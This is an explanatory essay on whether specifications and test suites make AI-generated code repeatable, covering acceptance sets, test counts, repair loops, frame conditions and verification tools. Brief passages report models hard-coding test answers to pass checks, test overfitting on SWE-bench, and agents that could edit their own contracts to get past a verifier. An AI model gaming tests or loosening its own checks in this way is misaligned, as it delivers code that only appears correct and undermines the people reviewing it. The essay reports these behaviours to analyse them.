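# Can specifications and test suites make AI-written code predictable?

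## What it would mean for generated code to be the same every time

In spec-driven development, people write down what a program must do and a language model writes the program. The description they write, called the specification, can be prose, something closer to code, or a formula in logic. It usually comes with a test suite, a finite set of checks that each run the program on a chosen case and pass or fail. Some developers hold that a precise specification and a test suite together make the model nearly as repeatable as a compiler, the tool that translates a programmer's code into instructions a machine can run. If they are right, nobody needs to read or keep the generated code, because anyone can produce it again from the specification.

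The practice has spread fast. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, counted 470,795 specification files in 73,030 public GitHub repositories, almost all of them first committed in 2025 or later. Tool makers promise predictable outcomes in their documentation, but published evaluations rarely cover projects other than their authors' own. The practitioners Agarwal and colleagues studied reported more reliable results, but also more planning and review work.

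### From specification to code

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files and runs commands in a loop until it declares a programming task finished. A developer gives it the specification and access to a folder of code. The agent reads the files, changes some of them, runs the test suite, and edits again in response to the error messages. Sometimes this produces a whole new program, but more often it produces a patch, a set of edits to an existing codebase. Zhang and Xia (2026) note in *Structured-Prompt-Driven Development (SPDD)* that most work on a system consists of enhancements. Tests that passed before the patch and must still pass after it are called regression tests.

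Alenezi (2026), in *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering*, writes the loop out as an algorithm. A generator takes the specification S and a context C (excerpts of the codebase, earlier error messages) and draws a candidate program from a probability distribution, so the same S and C can yield different programs on different runs. A validator then returns pass or fail. After a fail, the diagnostics go into the context and the generator draws again. After a pass, the candidate enters the system. If the generator uses up its budget of attempts, a person takes over. All the chance in this scheme sits in the generator; the validator gives the same verdict on the same program every time. (Alenezi's validator is wider than a test suite. It also runs static analysis, which inspects code without executing it, and checks contracts and rules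 about architecture.)

Repeatability depends partly on who writes the tests. *TDD inside the agent loop*, an article on test-driven development from the consultancy Thoughtworks, describes arrangements in which a person writes the tests, reviews each test the model writes, or leaves both the tests and the program to the agent. When the agent writes both, the tests may differ between runs just as the program may. The case for repeatability is stronger when a person has settled the tests beforehand.

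### What its holders claim

GitHub's *What is Spec-Driven Development?* says that "specifications become executable, directly generating working implementations". Tessl, which builds a tool for this, wants code always to derive from the specification, which would also describe the tests. *The Specification Spectrum* reports that some developers say they need only supply the tests and Claude will write the program. Mechanical Orchard notes that at least one library, Breunig's whenwords, already ships with specifications and tests but no code.

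*Spec-Driven Development* (Piskala, 2026) contrasts the request "Add photo sharing to my app" with a detailed specification. The request leaves the model to pick any plausible file formats, size limit, storage and permissions. The specification allows JPEG or PNG files up to 10 MB, names the storage service, lets only the uploader delete a photo, and limits the longer side of a stored photo to 1024 pixels. With fewer choices left to the model, two runs should have fewer ways to differ.

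Spec-driven development varies a good deal in practice. Böckeler (2025), in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, tried three tools. Amazon's Kiro leads the developer through three documents: requirements, design and tasks. GitHub's spec-kit produced eight files for a single feature. Tessl's framework ties each specification to one code file and can add a do-not-edit comment at the top of that file. Böckeler distinguishes three ways of using specifications. In spec-first work, the team writes a specification for the task at hand and may then drop it. In spec-anchored work, the team keeps the specification and updates it along with the code. In spec-as-source work, people edit only the specification.

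Generated code most needs to be the same every time under spec-as-source, because the team regenerates it at every change and can get different code each time. A spec-first team generates the code once, reviews it and keeps it, so it hardly matters whether a second run would have produced something different. For now, spec-as-source is more an aspiration than a common practice. *Introducing Consort* (2026) places Spec Kit, three other frameworks and its own on Piskala's version of the same scale, and finds none of them at spec-as-source.

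The more careful advocates don't promise identical code either. Piskala concedes that "even structured specs can lead to varying outputs". Zhang and Xia say their structured prompts reduce the model's randomness, but warn in the same article that such instructions rarely produce identical text on every run. When Böckeler generated code several times from one Tessl specification, the results differed, even though the specification covered only a single file. Böckeler then made the specification more and more specific to get more repeatable code, and ran into the old difficulty of writing a complete and unambiguous specification. That was one person's trial with a beta product, but it shows that making code more repeatable takes work on the specification.

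### The comparison with a compiler

The strongest version of the claim is about behaviour rather than text. MindStudio's *The Compiler Comparison* states it most plainly: the specification reproduces the behaviour, "even if two builds differ at the token level". Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model produces one after another. MindStudio has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells a product that builds applications from specifications, but the argument still deserves an answer.

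Part of the argument is that real compilers also produce varying output. A new compiler version emits different instructions for the same source, and timestamps and file paths end up in the binary. Engineers who want identical binaries have to pin the compiler version and control the build environment. MindStudio proposes treating generated code the same way, by pinning the specification, adding annotations wherever the prose is ambiguous, and using data schemas and tests to limit the remaining variation.

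This is right about compilers, but models are only partly like them. Once an engineer has pinned everything, a compiler's output depends on nothing else, whereas a model with a pinned specification still samples, so its output can vary. MindStudio itself lists another difference. A compiler rejects ambiguous input with an error, while a model resolves the ambiguity, by guessing if nobody has annotated it, so the author of the specification may not find out that something was unclear.

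Monperrus (2026), in *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, tested whether a coding agent could regenerate itself from its specification, much as a new compiler reaches a milestone when it can compile itself. Claude Code, an existing agent, wrote a new agent as a single Python file from a 926-word specification. The new agent then wrote another from the same specification. Monperrus checked both programs by hand, found that they satisfied the specification, and concluded that the implementation is disposable. This single run shows that regeneration can work, but it doesn't show how often, and checking by hand against 926 words leaves much of the programs' behaviour unexamined. The article also gives a heuristic that is more useful for judging predictability. If two engineers, or two models, work from the same specification, it was ambiguous wherever the visible behaviour of their programs differs.

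Sceptics reply that removing all the ambiguity amounts to programming. Haskell for all, a programming blog, finds that the specification for OpenAI's Symphony project, a published example of generating a project from a document, reads more like pseudocode. If that holds generally, the claim could still be true but would be less useful, because whoever wrote the specification would have done most of the coder's work. Böckeler also worries that spec-as-source might turn out both rigid and unrepeatable, whereas earlier attempts to generate business software from formal models were rigid but at least repeatable.

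Another defence, in *But LLMs are not deterministic!*, is that computers already contain unpredictable parts and engineers build dependable systems from them using specifications, tests and feedback. This is a fair argument for reliability, but two reliable programs can still differ, and whether that matters depends on where they differ.

### Five kinds of sameness

A small example makes the distinctions concrete. An online shop needs a function total(cart, code) that returns the sum of the prices in the cart, less 10% if the customer enters the code SAVE10. The test suite has three tests:

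- prices of 10 and 20, with no code, give 30;
- the same prices with SAVE10 give 27;
- an empty cart gives 0.

Suppose three runs of an agent produce three programs that each pass all three tests. Program A adds up the prices, takes off the discount if there is one, and returns the result. Program B writes the discounted prices back into the cart, then adds them up. Program C does what A does and rounds the result to whole cents.

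A and C return different totals for a single item costing 5 cents, bought with SAVE10. A returns 4.5 cents, while C returns 4 or 5, depending on its rounding rule. A and B return different totals when something calls the function twice on the same cart. With prices of 10 and 20 and the code SAVE10, B returns 27 the first time and changes the cart's prices to 9 and 18. The second time, it takes 10% off those prices and returns 24.30.

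"The same every time" can therefore mean at least five things.

| Kind of sameness | What has to match | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | every character | no | no |
| Same structure | the division into functions, modules and data types | yes | yes |
| Same results on the tested inputs | the outcome of every check in the suite | yes | yes |
| Same results on all inputs | the returned value for every possible cart and code | yes | no |
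| Same effect on the surrounding system | whatever else changes when the program runs | no | yes |

The "yes" for A and B on all inputs is correct because the two programs always return equal numbers when given equal carts. Even 24.30 is the correct total, less 10%, for a cart that holds 9 and 18. B differs from A in that it changed the cart.

Identical text also guarantees the other four kinds of sameness if the programs run in the same environment, but it does not make the program correct. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) describes asking three models from three companies to translate a one-line C function, which adds 1 to an integer, into Python. All three returned the same text, which mistakenly changed the function's meaning. At the largest integer C can hold, the C version has no defined result, while the Python version produces a bigger number.

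Many specifications leave structure open on purpose. Monperrus advises authors to name only inputs, outputs and conditions, which produces a behavioural specification. Zhang and Xia specify the names and parameters of individual functions, and a document that fixes how the program is divided in this way is a structural specification. A test suite constrains structure only where the tests call the code. The three cart tests need a function called total that takes two arguments, but the code behind it can be arranged in any way. In *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles*, Regehr (2026) wants to use automatic checks to remove every freedom that an agent could misuse, but reports knowing of no good check for architecture.

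A test suite can check sameness on the tested inputs, and that is as far as it goes. Alenezi's notation helps to show what this buys. Call the set of all programs that pass the validator the acceptance set. Alenezi's proposition is that validation limits the variation of the output to this set "over the properties expressed in S". With the three tests as the validator, the acceptance set of the cart function contains A, B and C, along with a program that merely looks up the answers 30, 27 and 0. (Regehr has seen models hard-code test cases into a program in just this way.)

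How much the output varies within the set is a separate matter. Take the simplest case, in which the agent draws a fresh program after each failure and learns nothing from the error messages. The chance of ending up with A is then

P(A | pass) = p(A) / (sum of p over all programs that pass),

where p is the model's own probability of writing each program. Suppose it writes A 90 times in 100, C 4 times, B twice, and a failing program the other 4 times. After filtering, A comes out 90 times in 96, or about 94%. The tests have removed the failures, but the odds among A, B and C are exactly what they were. Error messages can shift those odds in a real agent, though only runs that fail a test produce any. So a team may see the same program nearly every time and credit the tests, when the specification and the habits of the model did most of the narrowing.

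The compiler comparison requires generated code to behave the same on all inputs, and even a large test suite can fall well short of ensuring that. Regehr cites Claude's C Compiler, which an agent built against existing tests. It passed the "torture test suite" of the established compiler GCC but still had 34 easily found bugs that made it translate programs incorrectly. Regehr proposes adding random test-program generators to the agent's loop, since each one stands in for a vast collection of test cases.

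Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026), in *Djinnlang*, close the gap by proof. In their language people write only constraints on the output, and a model writes the code together with a proof that it meets them, which a verifier checks. They add one condition on the specification itself. If pre(x) means that the input x is allowed and q(x, o) that the specification accepts the output o for it, then the model must also prove that

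for all x, o₁ and o₂: if pre(x), q(x, o₁) and q(x, o₂), then o₁ = o₂.

The condition requires the specification to accept at most one output per input. A further proof shows that the specification accepts at least one. In the shop example, "the result lies within half a cent of the discounted sum" fails the condition because it accepts 4, 4.5 and 5 cents for the 5-cent item. "The result equals the discounted sum" meets the condition and rules out C. When the condition holds, Henniger and colleagues can say, as few others can, that people almost never need to read the generated code and that a developer can regenerate it at any time. The code's speed can still vary, as can anything else about it that its outputs do not show.

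Program B would satisfy a condition that covered only returned values. Djinnlang excludes it with a separate rule that a function may not change anything outside itself, though a procedure may. Ordinary languages seldom have such a rule, and the shop's specification has no frame condition, the part of a specification that states what must stay unchanged. A fourth test could catch B by calling the function twice on one cart, but someone would have to think of that test. The existing suite would also catch B if the first two tests happened to share a cart and run in the opposite order, because the discounted prices would carry over and the function would return 27 instead of 30 in the test without a code.

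Whether B does any harm depends on the code that calls it. In a codebase that builds a fresh cart for every call, nobody is undercharged, because the altered prices are discarded with the cart. But if one page calls total to display the amount and the next page calls it again on the same cart to charge the card, the customer sees 27 and pays 24.30. B's text and test results are the same in both cases. A developer could accept B in the first codebase and discover the fault months later, when somebody changes the checkout to reuse the cart.

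## What theory says a finite set of tests can settle

In the shop example, discarding the programs that failed a test left the odds among the rest unchanged. Suppose the model is less consistent and writes program A 60% of the time, B 25%, C 10%, and a broken program 5%. If the agent starts again from the original prompt after each failure, it ends up with A in 63.2% of runs, B in 26.3% and C in 10.5%.

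Statisticians call this rejection sampling, and allowing more attempts does little to improve it. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula. Let a be the chance that one attempt is correct and passes the tests, and s the chance that it passes at all, correct or not. With up to n attempts, the agent delivers a correct program with probability

(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ).

The second factor is the chance that at least one attempt passes, and it approaches 1 as n grows. The first factor does not depend on n. If only A is correct, then a is 0.60 and s is 0.95, so the product is 60% for one attempt, 63% for two, and 63.2% for a million.

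In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this ceiling on two sets of short programming exercises. They took programs that had passed the original tests and ran them against much larger suites. For some weaker models, the programs that had passed were correct less often than a single unfiltered attempt by GPT-4o, so no amount of resampling could have raised those models to GPT-4o's accuracy.

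Stronger models have a higher ceiling because they write fewer wrong programs, even though the tests catch a smaller share of them. On one of those sets, HumanEval, Iyengar found that 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed the original tests, compared with 31% of those by GPT-4o. Both models are old now, but the pattern held across the 17 that Iyengar compared. A team that moves to a stronger model can expect fewer faults, but also that its old test suite will miss a larger share of them.

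### Counting the tests

How many tests would be enough? Golatkar, Achille and colleagues (2026), in *Skeleton Coding*, put the question in this form:

- H is the set of all programs the agent could write;
- G is the part of H that the user would accept;
- p₀(h) is the probability that the agent writes program h when it has only the task description;
- D is a test suite, here a list of inputs with their correct outputs.

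Strike out every program that fails a test in D, rescale the rest so that their probabilities add up to 1, and write p₀(G | D) for the share that now belongs to acceptable programs. N is the size of the smallest suite for which

p₀(G | D) ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is the risk of an unacceptable program that the user will tolerate. Since this means the best suite anyone could choose, real suites will usually have to be larger.

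In the shop, suppose the user accepts only A. If δ is 0.4, N is zero, because the model already writes A 60% of the time. Adding a fourth test with a single 5-cent item and the code SAVE10 removes C and raises A's share to 60/85, or 70.6%. No further test of the returned total can raise it more, because A and B return the same total for every cart.

Golatkar and colleagues prove the general version. Let h₀ be a correct reference program and [h₀] the set of all programs that return the same outputs as h₀ on every input. If the acceptable programs are only some of those in [h₀], then for every test suite D

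p(G | D) ≤ p(G) / p([h₀]).

The proof is that every program in [h₀] passes every test that the reference passes, so no test removes any of them or changes their relative odds. For the shop, the right-hand side is 0.60/0.85, or about 70.6%, so N is infinite for a user who wants A with a higher probability than that.

This limit depends on what the tests observe. A test that also inspects the cart afterwards would rule out B. Golatkar and colleagues are thinking mainly of programs that use too many resources or are hard to maintain, and neither problem shows in the output.

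N also counts only the tests needed to get an acceptable program, which is a weaker aim than getting the same program on every run. If the user accepts both A and B, the four tests are enough, but runs still split between the two at 60 to 25.

### When the agent repairs its program

Most coding agents repair a failed program instead of starting again. The prompt for the second attempt then includes the first, which changes the model's probabilities and can shift the odds. The more often first attempts fail, the further the odds can shift. In the shop, 95% of runs pass on the first attempt, so if every run eventually passes, A's final share must be between 60% and 65%, whatever happens in the other 5%. If half of all first attempts failed, the repair step would decide half of the results.

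*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) compared repair with fresh attempts on 378 short Python tasks. A model that saw its own failed program returned a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% when it started again from the original prompt. For the smallest of three Qwen models, fresh attempts solved 74.9% of the tasks within eight retries and repair solved 68.8%. The gap shrank as first attempts got better, and at 7 billion parameters it was too small to distinguish from chance. Today's leading models are far stronger than any of these, so they may well lose no accuracy by repairing. However, the tendency to repeat the failed program was about equally strong at all three sizes. If that carries over to stronger models, a repair loop will tend to preserve the differences between the first drafts of different runs.

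A repair loop might also fit the program to the particular tests. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet fix real problems in Python projects and write its own tests for them. They then checked the patches with hidden tests and regression tests. Of 229 patches that passed the model's tests straight away, 50 (21.8%) failed this check. Another 22 passed the model's tests only after a repair loop, and 14 of those (63.6%) failed the check.

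The repair loop received only the problems on which the first attempt had failed, and these were probably harder. When Ahmed and colleagues withheld the tests and other diagnostic information, telling the model only whether it had passed, 8 of 14 repaired patches still failed. Difficulty, rather than repair itself, may therefore explain much of the gap.

### Why the number depends on the program's structure

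Filtering programs with tests doesn't change the relative odds of the ones that pass, but a user can still hope that good tests let few through. Golatkar and colleagues show that the number of tests this takes depends on how the agent chooses to build the program and is not a property of the task.

Their example is a program that reads a row of bits and returns 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. Take ten bits, which gives 1,024 possible inputs, and two ways of building the program:

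- In the special-case structure, the code gives the right answer everywhere except, possibly, on one input. There are 1,024 such programs: the correct one, and one for each input other than all zeros.
- In the counting structure, the code counts some of the bits and may leave out others. This also allows 1,024 programs, and only the one that counts all ten bits is correct.

Suppose the model is equally likely to write any of the 1,024 programs. In the special-case structure, each test can expose only one faulty program, so the user needs 1,023 tests. A user who would accept a 60% chance of success still needs all of them, because leaving even one faulty program untested reduces the chance to 50%. In the counting structure, an input with a single 1 shows whether the code counts that bit, so ten tests are enough, one for each bit.

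Suppose the user prepares those ten tests and the agent picks the special-case structure. The tests rule out ten faulty programs and leave 1,014, so the chance of having the correct one is 1 in 1,014. The user cannot tell from the test results that anything is wrong, because every remaining program passes.

If the agent was equally likely to choose either structure, 1,014 of the 1,015 equally likely programs that pass the ten tests have the special-case structure. Keeping only the programs that pass therefore favours the structure that the tests check least.

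Both counts have precedents in learning theory. In *On the Complexity of Teaching* (1992), Goldman and Kearns asked how many examples a teacher must show to single out one rule from a known set, when the learner may settle on any rule that fits the examples. They called the number needed for the hardest rule in the set the teaching dimension. For some sets it is one less than the number of rules, as in the special-case structure. For sets closed under exclusive-or, an operation that combines two rules into a third, they proved that it grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules, with a bound of ten for 1,024 rules.

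Goldman and Kearns also proved that removing a single rule makes the hardest sets easy. In the special-case structure, that rule is the correct program. A tester can identify any faulty program from its wrong answer on a single test, but has to rule out every faulty program to confirm the correct one.

Dijkstra (1970) had reached the same general view in *Notes on Structured Programming* by considering a hardware circuit that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There are 2⁵⁴ possible pairs, and testing them all at some tens of microseconds each would take more than 10,000 years. Dijkstra concluded that testing can show "the presence of bugs" but never their absence, and that how far anyone can establish a program's correctness "depends critically upon its internal structure". *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out an exception to the first conclusion, since testing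 can cover every input if a function has few enough of them.

### Testing the parts separately

A fixed structure also lets a tester look inside the program. Golatkar and colleagues describe a chain of stages, each of which reads one bit of the input and one bit from the stage before, and passes on one bit. An end-to-end test shows only the last stage's output. The correct program always returns 0. Each faulty program works like a combination lock and returns 1 for exactly one input. Its stages pass on 1 until an input bit fails to match the combination, and then pass on 0 regardless of the remaining bits. A tester who gets a 0 has therefore ruled out only one combination.

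If a model writes a chain of ten stages correctly half the time and otherwise picks a combination at random, a user needs 1,024 end-to-end tests to be certain the program is correct, and 911 even if they accept a 10% risk that it is wrong. But each stage has only four possible pairs of input bits, so the user can establish everything the program can do with 40 tests of individual stages.

Some long chains are easier to test. If every stage passes on any change in the bit it receives, faults can't disappear on the way to the output, and Golatkar and colleagues show that 11 end-to-end tests are then enough for the same ten stages.

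Before anyone can write the 40 tests, somebody has to decide what the stages are and what passes between them. Golatkar and colleagues therefore want users to supply a skeleton, a code-like structural specification that leaves the agent to fill in the functions. Most of the group work at Amazon, which sells tools for this kind of development, but the mathematics doesn't depend on that.

Separate checks also reduce the work of rejection sampling. Suppose a program has five parts and the model gets each one right half the time, independently of the rest. All five are right in one attempt out of 32, so an agent that rewrites the whole program after each failure needs 32 attempts on average. If it checks each part and rewrites only the ones that fail, it needs an average of two attempts per part. Each part is a fifth of the program, so those ten attempts amount to writing the whole program twice.

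Golatkar and colleagues prove that both methods are equally likely to return any given correct program, so checking the parts doesn't make the results of different runs any more alike, though it saves a great deal of work.

The calculation assumes perfect checks. If each check instead accepts every correct part and 10% of faulty ones, an accepted part is correct ten times in eleven, and all five are correct about 62% of the time. If a single check with the same error rate is applied to the whole program, an accepted program is correct only 24% of the time, because there are 31 faulty programs for every correct one. Dijkstra had multiplied probabilities in the same way to argue that each part of a large program must be almost certain to be correct.

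Both calculations also assume that correct parts always make a correct whole. Where they don't, the user needs some end-to-end tests as well.

### Why a longer prompt is not a filter

A specification can also go into the prompt, where it works differently from a test. Suppose the shop's owner adds the sentence "do not round the result". A filter that enforced this would remove C and leave A and B at 60 to 25. In probability theory, this is called conditioning, which removes the programs that violate the new information and keeps the relative odds of the rest. A model given the sentence may still write C occasionally, and it may also write B more often or less often than before, for reasons the owner could not foresee.

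*BED-LLM* (2025), a paper on models that ask questions to gather information, writes p(a | b) for true conditioning and p(a; b) when b merely influences a.

Conditioning on more information reduces uncertainty about the result, at least on average. Golatkar and colleagues point out that adding detail to a prompt carries no such guarantee, and in their experiments correct but overly detailed specifications made smaller models do worse. A developer can restore the guarantee only by checking the output and discarding what fails, which works only for requirements that somebody can check.

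Golatkar and colleagues cite *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) to support the claim that models do not condition. That paper found that models violate exchangeability, the principle that the order in which equivalent observations arrive should not affect the conclusion.

Newer results qualify this. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gave models invented classes of protein, exact probabilities for various measurements, and some measured results. It then asked how likely each class was given those results. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' answers were far from what Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on evidence, requires. With reasoning, recent models came very close on the simpler problems. On problems with no exact solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro came close once it could run code.

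A current model can often calculate a correct update, but that doesn't mean it writes programs with the probabilities the update would give. Filbry and colleagues asked models to state probabilities, whereas a coding agent writes a program without being asked to list every possible program and draw one at random. In another of their tests, models gave inconsistent probabilities much more often when related questions came up in separate conversations than in the same one. Repeated runs of a coding agent are normally separate conversations too.

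### How far the worst cases reach

Golatkar and colleagues built their examples to be hard, and they note that their bounds do not hold for every set of starting probabilities. Those probabilities matter a great deal. A model that has read thousands of programs for checking whether a number of bits is odd will not spread its attempts evenly over 1,024 variants when nearly all of them contain an arbitrary exception. If it writes the correct program 99% of the time, a user who accepts a 1% risk needs no tests. The theorems are more worrying for unfamiliar tasks, where the model has less to go on.

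The examples that need about a thousand tests also call for caution because each faulty program in them is wrong on only one input in 1,024. Goldman and Kearns mention a variation of their problem in which the teacher only has to exclude rules that are not close to the right one. By that standard, the special-case structure may need no tests either.

Ordinary random testing is good at finding frequent errors. A program that fails on one input in 100 has less than a 1% chance of passing 500 random tests, but the chance rises to about 61% if it fails on only one input in 1,024. Whether the rare failure matters depends on who supplies the inputs, since an attacker will look for the cases that random testing misses.

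These objections weaken the large numbers more than they weaken the point about structure. Even with a favourable model, the same ten tests can settle how one design behaves but not another, and a user who has not read the code doesn't know which design the agent chose. The user also can't calculate N for a real project, because nobody has a list of the programs a model might write and the probability of each.

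The result about odds doesn't depend on a worst case. With the code SAVE10, program C differs from A whenever the prices don't add up to a multiple of ten cents. A handful of carts with realistic prices would therefore expose C, though more carts would not expose B. The original suite missed C because its tests used round prices.

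## Why it is hard to specify that nothing else changes

The shop owner can rule out program B by adding one sentence to the specification: `total` must leave the prices in the cart as they were. But another run might produce a program that returns the right total and also lowers the stock count, overwrites the customer's saved address or marks the discount code as used. The specification would need a separate sentence to rule out each of these.

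### The frame problem

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes met this difficulty in 1969, while trying to express reasoning about actions in formal logic. In one of their examples, a person with a telephone and a phone book looks up the number of someone who is at home and dials it. McCarthy and Hayes wanted to prove that the two end up in conversation, but their premises did not rule out that looking up a number makes the telephone vanish or moves the other person out of the house. They had to add hypotheses, which they called "quite ad hoc", that after the look-up the caller still has the telephone and the other person is still at home.

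They also calculated that a larger example, with n actions and m facts that can change, may need n × m such hypotheses. The difficulty of having to state so many things that don't change is called the frame problem. Suppose the shop's code has ten functions and thirty pieces of data, which makes 300 pairs. If each function changes two pieces of data, 20 of the pairs are real effects, and the other 280 each need a statement that something stays the same. An eleventh function like the others adds 28 more statements, and if a new piece of data is added, somebody has to check all ten existing functions against it.

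One solution McCarthy and Hayes suggested was to list what an action changes and presume that everything else stays the same. In 1980 Raymond Reiter formalized this kind of presumption as a rule of logic, under which a fact that held before an action still holds afterwards unless something contradicts it. According to Lifschitz's *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, the rule remained suspect for years, until work on logic programming and satisfiability solvers vindicated it.

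Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter showed in 1995 that specifications of procedures have the same problem. Such a specification usually has a precondition, which must hold before the call, and a postcondition, which must hold after it. Neither gives a short way to say that the procedure changes only what it has to. The remedy that Borgida and his colleagues adapted from artificial intelligence is to state, for each piece of data, which procedures may change it. In the shop, one line could allow only addItem and removeItem to change a cart. That line also covers functions not yet written, which is useful when an agent will write them.

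### Listing what may change

Verification tools more often attach the list to the procedure. The tutorial for OpenJML, which checks Java programs against contracts written in JML, has an example with two counters. The method increment1 adds 1 to counter1, and its postcondition requires only that. A test sets both counters to 0 and calls increment1. The verifier can then prove that counter1 is 1, but not that counter2 is still 0. The method's code never touches counter2, but the verifier checks callers using only the method's contract, which doesn't rule out a change to counter2.

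Adding "counter2 is unchanged" to the postcondition would solve this one case. It isn't practical in general, partly because some data visible to a method's callers isn't visible to the method itself. The specification instead includes the clause "assignable counter1", and the verifier treats everything outside the clause as unchanged. Ten such clauses, with twenty entries in total, make the 280 statements unnecessary.

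The defaults differ between languages. If a JML contract has no such clause, the verifier assumes that the method may have changed anything, and can prove very little about its callers. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, a method without a "modifies" clause may not write to any object that already exists. Either tool therefore reports an error as soon as a forgotten clause matters, whereas a forgotten test produces no error.

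The cart function needs only a short contract in this language:

```
method Total(cart: array<real>, code: string) returns (t: real)
  ensures t == DiscountedSum(old(cart[..]), code)
```

The second line requires the result to equal the discounted sum of the prices before the call. Somebody has to define DiscountedSum separately, as a mathematical function. Total has no modifies clause, so it may not write to the cart. The three tests accept program B, but the verifier rejects it at the line that stores a discounted price, without running it. The verifier also rejects C, because C rounds. It accepts A once A's loop has the annotations that the proof needs.

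The contract allows the agent to write a program that copies the cart, discounts the copy and adds it up, because a method may always write to objects it has just created. Dafny rejects a program that discounts the prices in the original cart and restores them before returning, because it forbids the write itself, even of a value that is already there. Unless something else reads the cart in the meantime, no caller could tell the difference. Cok and Leavens describe a common case in which JML's rule is too strict in this way. Methods that keep a hidden cache of earlier results fail JML's test for methods without side effects, although callers see none. Cok and Leavens propose a looser test based on what callers can observe.

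In a large codebase the clauses also have to be consistent, because a method's clause must permit whatever the methods it calls may write. Suppose an agent's patch adds a write to existing data deep inside the shop's code. The verifier will reject each direct or indirect caller until somebody widens that caller's clause, and a reviewer can see those edits. But an agent that is allowed to edit the contracts can do this itself, so the safeguard works only if a person reviews changes to the clauses.

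### Inside the permitted area

A modifies clause restricts where a procedure may write but not what it writes there. The function addItem has to change the cart, so its clause names the cart. A version that also doubles the price of every item already in the cart still satisfies that clause. To exclude it, the author must add to the postcondition that the old items keep their prices, which is the frame problem again on a smaller scale. Authors can reduce the problem by naming smaller areas. Dafny lets them permit changes to a single field of an object, but it has no such shorthand for the elements of an array.

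Two names can also refer to the same piece of memory. *AutoFraming* (Zhou, Luo and Xu, 2026) gives the example of a C function that reads two numbers from a buffer and stores their sum at an address chosen by the caller. An existing tool used a language model to write a contract that permits the function to write only to that address, and a verifier proved that the function satisfies the contract. But suppose the buffer holds 3 and 5, and the caller asks for the sum to go into the buffer's second slot. The function first copies the 3 into that slot, then adds the slot's contents, which are now 3 instead of 5, and leaves 6 there instead of 8. The function wrote only to the permitted address, so to rule out this error the contract should also have required the address to lie outside the buffer.

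Contracts written by models often have such gaps. Zhou and colleagues developed a method that uses program analysis to find possible overlaps before a model writes the contract. In their own test on 84 functions from real C systems, it produced error-free frame conditions for 92.9% of them, compared with about a third for the best earlier tool. The earlier tool had managed 80.4% on 51 textbook-style functions, so performance on textbook examples is a poor guide to performance on real code. All these tools derive the contract from code that already exists. Given program B, a perfect tool would list the cart among the things the function may change. That would help a reviewer who reads the list, but B would still satisfy the contract.

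### The frame rule

Separation logic, a system for proving things about programs that change memory, handles overlap and unchanged data together. Its contracts have the form {P} C {Q}: if P holds beforehand and the program C finishes, Q holds afterwards. Its distinctive symbol is a star. P * F means that memory splits into two parts with no cell in common, one satisfying P and the other F. The frame rule, as MPI-SWS's *Basics of separation logic* gives it, is

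from {P} C {Q}, infer {P * F} C {Q * F},

provided that C assigns to no variable that F mentions.

In the shop, let P be "the cart holds 10 and 20, and the code is SAVE10", and let Q be "the cart holds 10 and 20, and the result is 27". Program A satisfies this contract, but B doesn't, because it leaves 9 and 18 in the cart. Now let F be "the stock count is 5". By the rule, the stock count is still 5 after A has run, with no further proof needed. F could also be a fact about loyalty points, even if they were added to the shop years after somebody proved the contract. The contract's author needs to describe only the cells that the function uses, called its footprint, and doesn't have to know what else the codebase contains.

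This works because a contract in separation logic guarantees more than an ordinary postcondition. O'Hearn (2019), in *Separation Logic*, explains that if a program starts with part of memory satisfying P, it will never touch existing cells outside that part. The contract also rules out the buffer example if it joins the buffer and the output address with a star, since no cell can be in both parts. O'Hearn, who helped develop the logic, named the rule in homage to the frame problem.

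Infer, an automatic checker based on separation logic, was catching thousands of bugs a month at Facebook when O'Hearn wrote. But Infer checks for particular kinds of error and does not prove that a program meets a full specification.

### What the clauses do not cover

These methods protect only the state included in the model. In Dafny, that means memory reached through references. A version of total that prints every customer's discount code satisfies the contract above, and the verifier reports printing inside functions only if the developer turns on an option that tracks it. A database table, a file or an entry in another company's system isn't a memory location, so a developer can't list it in a modifies clause unless somebody models it first. The clause also doesn't limit how long a call takes. If a new version of total takes four seconds and the checkout page times out after three,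 the shop loses the sale even though the code satisfies every contract.

People can extend the model, but it takes work. Researchers have used separation logic to verify a file system that survives crashes, which O'Hearn counts among the significant verification efforts. An easier but coarser method is to restrict which parts of a program may interact with outside systems. Golatkar and colleagues include permitted calls in the skeletons they want users to write. If the skeleton doesn't allow `total` to call the database module, a simple check can reject a program in which it does, without any proof. This check can't help with `addItem`, which needs the database.

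Another gap is behaviour that callers rely on but no contract mentions. According to Hyrum's law, once an interface has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviours, whatever the contract guarantees. Suppose a function returns the items in a cart, in no guaranteed order. The current version happens to return them in the order the customer added them, and the invoice page relies on that order to match items with gift messages. A new version sorts them by name. It satisfies the contract and doesn't modify any data, but customers get the wrong messages.

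Hyrum's law matters more for generated code than for code that people maintain by hand. A developer who edits one function usually leaves the accidental behaviour of the others alone. Regenerating a whole program from its specification can change anything the specification leaves open, including the order of lists, the wording of errors and the speed of each call. These changes are harmless only if no caller depends on what changed.

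Finally, two changes can each work alone but cause an error when combined. Suppose one patch makes the `total` function return cents, 2700 instead of 27, and corrects every page that calls it. Another patch, started from the older code, adds a page that displays the total. Both pass their tests, but once they are combined, the new page displays 2700 instead of 27. *Keeping master green at scale* (Ananthanarayanan et al., 2019) describes such conflicts at Uber, where thousands of engineers submit changes to one shared codebase. Even when each change has passed its local tests, large numbers of them can conflict when combined.

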